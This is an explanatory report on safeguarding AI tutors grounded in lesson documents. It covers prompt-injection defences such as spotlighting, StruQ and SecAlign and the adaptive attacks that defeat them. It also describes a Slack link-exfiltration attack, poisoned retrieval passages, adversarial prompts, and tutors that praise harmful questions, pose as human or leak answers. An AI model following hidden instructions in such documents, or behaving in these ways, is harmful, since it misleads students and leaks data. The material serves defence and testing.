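A more accurate classifier won't help when the rule is too broad. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image filters, includes a sample policy for a children's learning platform that blocks any image whose text contains political propaganda or slogans. A filter that applied this rule perfectly would remove every poster from a lesson on wartime propaganda, and an accuracy test would count each removal as correct. The study's sample policy for a political news site allows the same content. Schools could avoid much over-blocking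 by writing different rules for each subject, which costs less than a better model.

Word lists have the same weakness. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines a blocklist of sexual terms and cites earlier research in which such lists suppressed sex educators' work. The judgements of three modern guardrails correlated significantly with the list's. This is a reason to test a modern guardrail on health lessons before assuming that it will classify them correctly, although the correlation may only mean that all four detect sexual content.

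### What small error rates do to a large library

When few students cheat, many of a filter's alarms are false, as the grading example showed. The same happens in a library where few documents are hostile. Suppose a school system's library has 10,000 documents, of which 100 (1%) are hostile, and a filter detects 90% of the hostile documents and wrongly flags 3.6% of the good ones. The 3.6% is Prompt Guard's false-alarm rate on Maiorano's programming questions, used here only as a plausible number, and the other figures are invented.

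The filter catches 90 hostile documents and misses 10. It also blocks 3.6% of the 9,900 good documents, which is about 356. Of the 446 documents it blocks, only one in five is hostile. In general, if p is the share of documents that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of blocked documents that are hostile is

pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f).

The table changes one assumption at a time.

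| Assumption changed | Hostile documents caught | Hostile documents missed | Good documents blocked | Share of blocked documents that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 356 | 20% |
| Detection rises to 99% | 99 | 1 | 356 | 22% |
| False positives fall to 0.36% | 90 | 10 | 36 | 72% |
| Only 0.1% of documents are hostile | 9 | 1 | 360 | 2% |
| 10% of documents are hostile | 900 | 100 | 324 | 74% |

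Better detection removes most of the misses, but only a lower false positive rate reduces the number of good documents blocked by mistake. The last two rows show why the same setting shouldn't be used for every source. In a library of licensed textbooks, where hostile documents are very rare, almost everything this filter blocked would be harmless. In a collection that strangers can add to, the same filter with the same error rates might be well worth having.

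The filter is still useful in the original example, because it reduces the share of hostile documents from one in 100 to about one in 955. The harm it does depends on which good documents it blocks. If 1,000 of the 9,900 good documents deal with sensitive subjects and account for 300 of the false alarms, the filter blocks 30% of the good documents on those subjects and about 0.6% of the rest. A history teacher would therefore want it switched off, even though a mathematics teacher would find it excellent.

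Sending flagged documents to a person instead of blocking them would recover most of the harmless ones. At ten minutes each, 446 documents would take about 74 hours to review, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for the whole library.

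## What limits the damage when a bad document gets through?

Some hostile documents will get past any filter. How much damage they do depends partly on how the developer trained the model and partly on the software around it.

### Training a tutor on lesson material

For LearnLM-Tutor's extra safety training, Jurenka and colleagues paired harmful conversations with good replies, using lesson material from many subjects. They wrote some of the learners' questions and took others from failures found in red teaming. In the automated part of the red teaming, a program rephrased the tutor's replies as new learner questions, sampled several answers at each step and kept those that most clearly broke a policy. This found failures that appear only after several exchanges.

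The tutor's rule of attributing opinions to their source, rather than repeating them as fact, can protect a student from a slanted lecture even when nobody has noticed the slant, because the tutor doesn't have to decide whether the lecturer is right. The rule does less against a false date, which doesn't look like an opinion.

As a side effect of being trained to teach, early versions of the model often praised a harmful question before declining to answer it. The teaching examples contained many warm replies meant to encourage learners to ask more questions, so the model also learned to respond warmly to questions that didn't deserve it. To correct this, the team automatically removed praise for off-topic questions from the training data and added more safety examples.

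The table gives the failure rates for five successive versions of the model.

| Failure | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a harmful question | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Pretends to have created the lesson | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Pretends to be human | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

It took longer to stop the tutor from pretending to have created the lesson than from pretending to be human. Claiming to have created the lesson matters for hostile material because a tutor that speaks as the lecturer will present the lecturer's opinions as its own, which defeats the attribution rule.

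These 2024 results come from questions chosen to provoke the failures, so they don't show how often students encountered them. They measure the tutor's manner and don't cover how often it repeated a lesson's opinions as fact. They do show that training for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safety, and that more training can repair most of the damage once someone notices it.

### Separating instructions from data

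Spotlighting, the optional feature in Microsoft's Foundry, alters a document's text so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on now-obsolete GPT models. They put markers around the document, replaced every space in it with an unusual character, or encoded all of it in base64. In the system instructions, they explained the marking and told the model not to follow any instructions in the document.

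The researchers tested this on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, a warning alone made almost no difference, and markers around the document cut the attack success rate by about half. Replacing the spaces cut the rate from roughly 50% to 3.1%, and encoding the document cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at ordinary language tasks, but GPT-4 still performed well.

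Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that spotlighting achieves these results mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an attack, so the model is less likely to read them as a command. If so, the model may not have learned to ignore commands in marked text at all. Google also estimates that the marking roughly doubles the number of tokens in untrusted text. That adds little when the text is one email in a long prompt, but in a grounded tutor the lesson may be most of the prompt.

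A more thorough approach is to change the model as well as the text. Databases had a similar weakness when programs sent them commands and data in a single string, and programmers fixed it by sending the two separately. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. Its software puts reserved tokens between the developer's instructions and the data, and removes any copies from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The researchers then train the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data.

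Let x be an input that contains a hidden instruction, and y⁺ the correct answer to the developer's instruction. For these examples, StruQ's training minimises

−log p(y⁺ | x),

which means making the correct answer more probable. The success rate of every hand-written attack they tested fell below 2%. Attacks that a program had optimised did better. On a Llama model, one fell from 97% to 9% and another only from 97% to 58%. A database enforces its separation in code, whereas StruQ's model has only learned to ignore instructions in the data, and such learning can fail.

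Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that StruQ trains a model to give the correct answer but not to avoid the attacker's. A model can answer in countless ways, so making the correct answer more likely doesn't necessarily make the attacker's answer unlikely. SecAlign therefore adds y⁻, the answer that follows the hidden instruction, and trains the model to favour the correct answer, y⁺, over it. Nobody has to label these pairs by hand, because the correct answer is always the one that follows the developer's instruction. After this training, which used only two simple kinds of attack, hand-written attacks never succeeded and most optimised attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time.

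All three results come from the defences' own designers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave attackers plenty of computing power and let them adapt to each defence. The attack success rate rose from about 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95% against spotlighting, and from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign. StruQ failed in every case they tried. Separate detectors did little better. PIGuard, the better guardrail in the grading experiment, let through 71% of adaptive attacks. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting.

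The drop is smaller against a less powerful attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defences on a small Qwen model. The highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. One likely reason for the weakness is that, as *LocalAlign* (2026) points out, StruQ and Meta SecAlign learn from templates or hand-designed attacks, which cover only a few of the forms an instruction can take.

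A stranger who plants a page in a course folder usually can't watch the tutor's replies and revise the page hundreds of times, so separation may still stop many of these attacks. A student attacking their own tutor can keep trying, so the figures for adaptive attacks are a better guide in that case.

Separating instructions from data doesn't help with a document that is harmful but contains no instructions to the model. If a pupil asks for a translation of the fascist pamphlet, the instruction comes from the pupil and the pamphlet is data, so a model with perfect separation would translate it faithfully. It would also repeat a false melting point from a worksheet, because a false statement isn't a command. Telling the model to check the text for harm before starting, as Chu and colleagues did, helps with the pamphlet but wouldn't catch the false melting point.

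### Answering from each passage separately

When a tutor retrieves several passages, its software can limit how much any one of them affects the answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RobustRAG, a method it uses for comparison. RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage alone and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can't influence how the model reads the others.

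Suppose a tutor retrieves five passages about the enzyme amylase and the software takes the most common answer. If three honest passages give 37°C as the best temperature and two planted ones give 70°C, the tutor answers 37°C. A third planted passage in place of an honest one reverses the result. In general, if c passages lead to the correct answer and w are planted, this simple vote is certain to be right when

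c > w.

If every honest passage leads to the correct answer, the majority vote is correct as long as fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Who Taught the Lie?* that RobustRAG fails once an attacker has poisoned more than half. But honest passages often lack the answer or are out of date. If two of five passages are planted and only one of the three honest ones mentions the temperature, the planted answer wins by two votes to one.

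Voting would have protected few of the questions in PoisonedRAG's main test on Natural Questions, because nearly all the retrieved passages were planted. It should work much better against a single planted page, but the software should count one vote per document. Otherwise, a long hostile document cut into several chunks could win the vote alone.

Having the model answer from each passage separately and then taking a vote has drawbacks. The model must produce an answer for every passage, and it may be unable to answer a question that compares two passages, since it sees only one at a time. Votes are easy to count when the answer is a temperature or a date, but not when it is an explanation of why a revolution began. Voting also can't protect a tutor that works from a single fixed lesson, because there is no second source to check it against.

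For a harmful question, the result depends on how the software counts passages that don't contain an answer. If only the planted passage out of five contains the dangerous answer, the other four should produce "not in the source". The tutor withholds the answer if the software counts those four responses as votes, but gives it if the software ignores them.

Some models already decline to answer when their sources look doubtful. In Cui and Liu's tests, GPT-5-mini declined 88% to 97% of questions with poisoned sources and gave a planted answer to 3% to 10%. This caution helps a tutor only if the model still answers when its sources are sound.

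### Checking the answer and limiting what it can do

An output check examines the finished reply before the student sees it, so it can catch a problem whichever document caused it. It is most reliable when ordinary code can recognise what must not appear. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model's prompt, adapting after each failure. It was tested against nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a filter in the application's code let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts.

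A tutor could use such a filter to hold back an answer key or the names of pupils in a confidential file. The result is weak evidence about harmful content, because a program can compare a reply with a known secret but has no list of every slanted summary or dangerous instruction. To catch those, the developer needs a classifier or a second language model, which will make the same kinds of errors that guardrails make elsewhere.

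Limits on links, images and tools reduce what a hidden instruction can achieve if the model follows it. Google stopped the NotebookLM leak by closing the route through images, but data can also leak through links. Chen and colleagues' SecAlign paper describes an attack on Slack's AI assistant in which the attacker posted an instruction in a public channel. When a user later asked about confidential information, the assistant retrieved both the information and the instruction, then put the information in a link that sent it to the attacker when the user clicked. Blocking outside images without also restricting links would not have prevented this leak.

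A developer can allow links only to approved sites, remove tools the tutor doesn't need, and keep confidential files out of prompts that contain text from strangers. If the tutor has no way to send email, a malicious document can't make it send one, however cleverly the document is written. Developers don't have to predict what an attacker will write to use these limits, but the argument for them is based on how leaks happen rather than on measured success rates.

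### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Once someone reports a bad answer, the school needs to find the passage behind it, or the tutor will give the same answer to the next student. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this with the model's attention weights. Averaging the weights over a whole passage works poorly because a few tokens carry most of the useful signal, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights in each passage. Similar planted passages also share the model's attention, which makes each one look less important, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of the passages.

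Researchers tested AttnTrace by planting five false texts for each question and using it to identify the five of 50 retrieved passages that most influenced the answer. On HotpotQA, 95% of the passages it identified were planted, compared with 80% for the best earlier method. AttnTrace took about 8 seconds per answer on a powerful graphics processor, while the earlier method took 135. Finding hidden instructions in documents of 10,000 to 18,000 words took 19 to 44 seconds.

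AttnTrace always flags five passages in these tests, so if only three are planted, at least two of the five are not. A teacher should read them before deleting any. In one test, removing all five cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 49% to 4%. The method needs access to a model's attention weights, which companies usually keep private, but an open model can stand in for the one that wrote the answer. When GPT-5 wrote the answers, the method still found 97% of the planted passages.

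Tracing can also help a detector that performs poorly on long documents. DataSentinel, which detects hidden instructions, flagged every clean document in one of Wang and colleagues' tests. Running it on only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest cut its false positive rate to 6%, but it then missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type.

Cui and Liu's system traces a bad answer to the exact words that caused it, so that a school can delete one false sentence and keep the rest of the chapter. The system records the prompt for each answer. When someone reports a bad answer, it hides one passage of the prompt at a time, reruns the model and checks whether the bad answer disappears. It then does the same with the sentences and phrases in the passage that affected the answer most. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals.

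F1 measures how well the words the system picked out match the planted words, with 1 being a perfect match. Average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. The method can take many reruns. An easy case may need only one, but a hard one can involve reruns for five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases in each of up to three rounds, plus a few more to trim the result. The system starts by looking for the wrong answer's words in the sources, so it works better on a false name or date than on a summary that leaves one side out.

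Both methods depend on someone noticing the bad answer and on a record of the passages the model read.

### Which defence stops which material?

The table compares how well the defences work against each of the four kinds of hostile material. Where no experiment has tested a combination, the entry is inferred from how the defence works.

| Defence | Harmful content | Harmless text that makes a forbidden question on topic | False claims | Hidden instructions |
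|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training on lesson material | Helps if the training covered similar material | Helps the tutor refuse even when the question is on topic | Little effect | Little effect unless the training included them |
| Attributing opinions to the source | Doesn't stop it | Keeps the source's opinions from becoming the tutor's | Shows who made the claim, but not that it is false | Doesn't stop them |
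| Separating instructions from data | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop them | Stops many simple attacks, but few by a determined attacker |
| Answering from each passage and voting | Helps only if silent passages count as votes | Doesn't stop it | Stops them for short answers if correct votes outnumber planted ones | Stops them on the same condition |
| Output check | Stops what the checker recognises | Stops what the checker recognises | Misses them without a better source | Stops leaks of known secrets, but can miss a slanted answer |
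| Limits on links, images and tools | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop them | Stops leaks and actions through the blocked routes, but not changed answers |
| Tracing | Finds the source after a report | Little use, since the source is harmless | Finds the source after a report | Finds the source after a report |

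## How should a grounded tutor be tested?

A tutor can refuse a question in one lesson and answer it badly in another, so a test has to vary the lesson as well as the question. The test also has to cover the whole product, because the filters, the retriever and the model's training all affect what the student reads.

### How Google tested LearnLM-Tutor

Google's 2024 red teaming of LearnLM-Tutor is a useful example. Human testers worked from the tutor's written policies, with help from YouTube's Trust and Safety team. They chose both the lessons and the questions, so they could pair a question with the lesson most likely to cause trouble. Google also had its own staff use the tutor and look for faults.

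The automatic search mentioned earlier, which Jurenka and colleagues used to find conversations that break a particular policy, works in rounds:

1. A language model writes an arbitrary question about the lesson.
2. The tutor answers it several times, since its replies vary.
3. A language model scores each reply by how badly it breaks the policy.
4. The program keeps the worst conversations and drops the rest.
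5. A language model turns each remaining reply into something a learner might ask next, and the tutor answers again.

Each search starts with a question about the lesson, so it can find failures that occur without a hostile opening. Sampling more replies in each round makes the search slower but finds rarer failures. The team tried several wordings of the scoring instructions to catch more kinds of violation, and people then read the resulting conversations.

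The search can show that a failure exists but not how common it is, because it keeps only the worst replies. It also misses any violation that the scoring model doesn't detect. It changes only the conversation, so someone still has to choose the lessons, and running it on a hundred algebra lessons would reveal little about how the tutor handles an extremist's speech.

Jurenka and colleagues used separate sets of questions to compare failure rates between versions of the tutor. Every such test is worth repeating on every version, because one failure rate can rise while another falls. Between versions 0 and 2, LearnLM-Tutor stopped pretending to be human, but the rate at which it pretended to have visual input rose from 0.09 to 0.22. That rate did not fall to zero until version 4.

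### Why a test without documents misleads

Testing a tutor without its documents can make it look more or less dangerous than it is. LearnLM-Tutor did better on RealToxicityPrompts when its prompt included a lesson, while Llama-3-8B did much worse on harmful questions when it was given documents. An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in all 16 of their risk categories when given Wikipedia passages, but in only 7 without documents, with the highest rates for unlicensed legal advice, malware and tailored financial advice. A developer who used the test without documents to decide which categories to check would have missed the other nine.

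Tests without documents are still useful for shortlisting models. When An and colleagues added passages, the eleven models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same, with Gemma-7B the main exception. But a good result in these tests isn't enough to approve a tutor for use.

Developers also test models with adversarial prompts, which are harmful questions altered to get past a refusal. An and colleagues tested whether prompts found without documents still work when the model is given documents. They used two programs that add text to a question and keep adjusting that text to make the model comply. For each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, they chose 50 questions that the model refused both with and without documents, and ran each program five times per question.

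The prompts that the programs found for Llama-3-8B often worked without documents, but most failed when the model also received retrieved passages. Mistral had a similar but smaller drop. The researchers then had the programs adjust the prompts with five retrieved passages in place. The adjusted prompts worked well with those passages but less well in the full system. A retriever searches with the whole question, including the added text, so it returned different passages from those five.

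A developer who tries a collection of known chatbot attacks on a grounded tutor may therefore see most of them fail, but that doesn't show that the tutor is safe. The same Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to about 9% of harmful questions when its prompt included passages, even though nobody had tuned those questions against it. An and colleagues tested only two small models, so the drop may be larger or smaller in other models. If a tutor uses one short, fixed lesson, the wording of a question can't change the material, so only the first problem applies.

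Testers should run the retriever again for every attempt and save the passages it returns. Otherwise they can't tell whether an attack failed because the model resisted it or because the retriever returned different passages.

### A grid of questions and material

RAG-Safety-Bench put harmful questions to models under four document conditions. A test of a whole product also needs acceptable questions and hostile documents. One way to organise it is a grid that pairs three kinds of question (ordinary, borderline and forbidden) with five kinds of material.

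In an invented example, a developer tests a history tutor with:

- no material;
- normal lessons, which are textbook chapters on the economy of the 1930s;
- sensitive but legitimate lessons, which are chapters that quote fascist propaganda and explain it;
- harmful documents, which are fascist pamphlets that blame a minority for unemployment, with no commentary;
- the economy chapters again, each with a hidden instruction to recommend a certain shop.

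An ordinary question is why unemployment was high, a borderline one is why people believed the pamphlets, and a forbidden one is a request for a new pamphlet against the minority. The developer uses the same questions with all five kinds of material, so that differences in the results come from the material. The developer also decides in advance what counts as a violation, such as stating the pamphlet's accusation as fact, writing new propaganda or recommending the shop.

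Let v(q, m) be the share of replies that violate a policy when the tutor gets questions of kind q with material m. The change against no material is

Δ(q, m) = v(q, m) − v(q, none).

The developer also records the reason for each refusal: the question was off topic, the request was harmful, the information was missing or a filter blocked the material. Finally, the share of legitimate lessons blocked is

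b = legitimate lessons blocked ÷ legitimate lessons tested.

Suppose the developer writes 10 questions of each kind and asks each one once with each of 20 documents. The developer also asks each question 20 times without material, so each cell of the table is based on 200 replies. The violation rates in the table are invented and given in percent.

| Question | No material | Normal lesson | Sensitive but legitimate | Harmful | Containing instructions |
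|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| Borderline | 4 | 2 | 6 | 25 | 15 |
| Forbidden | 5 | 1 | 14 | 30 | 8 |

Harmful documents raise the violation rate for ordinary questions by 18 percentage points. A filter on students' messages couldn't prevent this, because the questions are harmless. The developer would have to filter the documents or train the tutor to attribute the pamphlet's claims to its author.

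Normal lessons lower the rate at which the tutor answers forbidden questions from 5% to 1%, while sensitive lessons raise it to 14%. A developer who tested only normal lessons would conclude that lessons make the tutor safer. The tutor's reasons for refusing can explain the difference. Suppose it refused 198 of 200 forbidden questions asked with normal lessons, 150 because they were off topic and only 40 because they were harmful. Most of the protection would then come from the mismatch between question and lesson, and a forbidden question about propaganda would no longer be off topic in a chapter on propaganda. Recording the reasons would also show when a model refuses because it reads documents badly, as Gemma-7B did with many questions.

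The developer should compare a tampered document with its clean version as well as with no material. The hostile documents are altered economy chapters, so the unaltered chapters are a better comparison for measuring the effect of hidden instructions. On forbidden questions, the rate with the hostile documents is 8%, seven points higher than with the unaltered chapters. It is only three points higher than with no material, and with 200 replies in each cell, a difference that small could easily be chance.

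The filter makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose it blocked 6 of the 20 sensitive lessons, so b is 30% for that group, and the tutor gave a preset message whenever a lesson was blocked. The 60 forbidden requests made with those six lessons produced no violations, so all 28 violations came from the other 140 requests, a rate of 20%. The 14% in the table is the rate for the product with its current filter. If the developer relaxed the filter to stop losing good chapters, the rate could rise towards 20%.

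Twenty lessons are also too few to show that a filter rarely blocks good material. A filter that wrongly blocked one normal lesson in ten would still have about a 12% chance of blocking none of the 20. Asking more questions about the same lessons wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show how the filter treats other lessons.

Testers may need to repeat the grid in each language students use, and over several exchanges. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop where participants tested chatbots in two roles, one of them a classroom history assistant. A participant falsely told the assistant that Freud was afraid of spiders, and it repeated the claim in later replies. When participants switched from English to Spanish, models that had kept appropriate boundaries began giving unrequested advice on infidelity.

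### What current tests of tutors cover

Tests designed for tutors have focused on what the student says. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for mathematics, physics and chemistry with 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations. It covers 11 kinds of harm, most of them harms to learning, such as giving away an answer or encouraging dependence on the tutor. The researchers tested ten open models and GPT-5-mini, and three other language models judged the replies by majority vote.

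Conversations usually gave worse results than single questions. The average harm rate for over-trust, dependence and emotional attachment rose from 17.7% on single questions to 77.8% in conversations, although the rate for false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. In physics, GPT-5-mini's harm rate was above 60% in two of the 11 categories on single questions and in ten during conversations. Length may not be the only cause of the worse results, because the simulated students pushed harder with each message.

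Hazra and colleagues used a language model to turn existing exam-style questions into risky student messages. Their method doesn't add or change any lessons, so the benchmark can't measure how a tutor responds to a bad source.

The study that comes closest to testing source material is *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026). It gave tutors 240 mathematics problems with the correct solutions and told them not to reveal the answers. Simulated students then tried to get the answers out of them. With attack messages written by people, tutors revealed the answer most often when the student invented a reason for revealing it (74% of conversations on average) and least often under emotional pressure (47%).

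The results depended heavily on the simulated student. When the researchers only told a model to act as a hostile student, one tutor, Qwen2.5-32B, revealed the answer in 4% of conversations. But in 75% of all conversations, the "student" gave the answer itself, often after following the tutor's hints. After the researchers trained the student model on examples of hostile conversations, the same tutor revealed the answer in 70%. A low failure rate can therefore mean that the tester was weak. Having the tutor plan its teaching before each reply cut its rate from 70% to 3%, though a smaller tutor with this defence still failed in 38% of conversations. GPT-5 was much better at withholding answers, but its hints sometimes gave too much away.

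Zhao and colleagues varied the attack and the tutor, but every tutor had the correct solution in its prompt. Removing the solution would show how often a tutor reveals an answer it has worked out itself, and replacing it with a wrong one would show whether the tutor passes on the error.

Field studies can measure how often real students cause trouble, which tests with simulated students can't. In *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, Levonian and Henkel (2024) studied Rori, the GPT-3.5 mathematics tutor used mainly by middle-school students from low-income families in four African countries. Seventeen educators and designers first held 57 conversations in which they tried to make the chat fail. The team used their feedback to set the filters, then analysed 8,755 conversations with 8,168 students.

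The filters flagged fewer than 8 in every 10,000 student messages, and the researchers found none of the model's messages objectionable. They also read 48 conversations in which a student's message came close to the filter's threshold. In 40 of these, the student needed correcting or a careful reply, and the model failed to provide this in 3 of the 40.

These conversations took place before the mathematics began and followed a fixed plan about the belief that practice improves ability. The researchers did not vary any source documents. The later journal article, *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning*, reports that retrieval improved the quality of replies, but that finding doesn't show how a hostile source would affect them.

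A developer can still use Rori's figures to interpret a grid. Suppose the invented history tutor receives 10,000 questions with sensitive lessons, of which 8 are forbidden and the rest ordinary. At the rates in the table, the forbidden questions would produce about one violation and the ordinary questions about 100. One new propaganda pamphlet may do more harm than many slanted summaries, so the developer has to consider the severity of violations as well as their number. The proportion of forbidden questions could also be higher in a tutor that lets students talk more freely than Rori did.

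A school can't ethically test filters by giving pupils hostile lessons, but it could compare two filters on legitimate ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms that randomly assigned each tutoring session to LearnLM or a human tutor, so the researchers could compare the two on the same students. A school could assign filters to sessions in the same way and check which one left pupils without the material they needed. Like the LearnLM trial, this comparison would measure immediate effects but not what pupils lose over a year of missing chapters.
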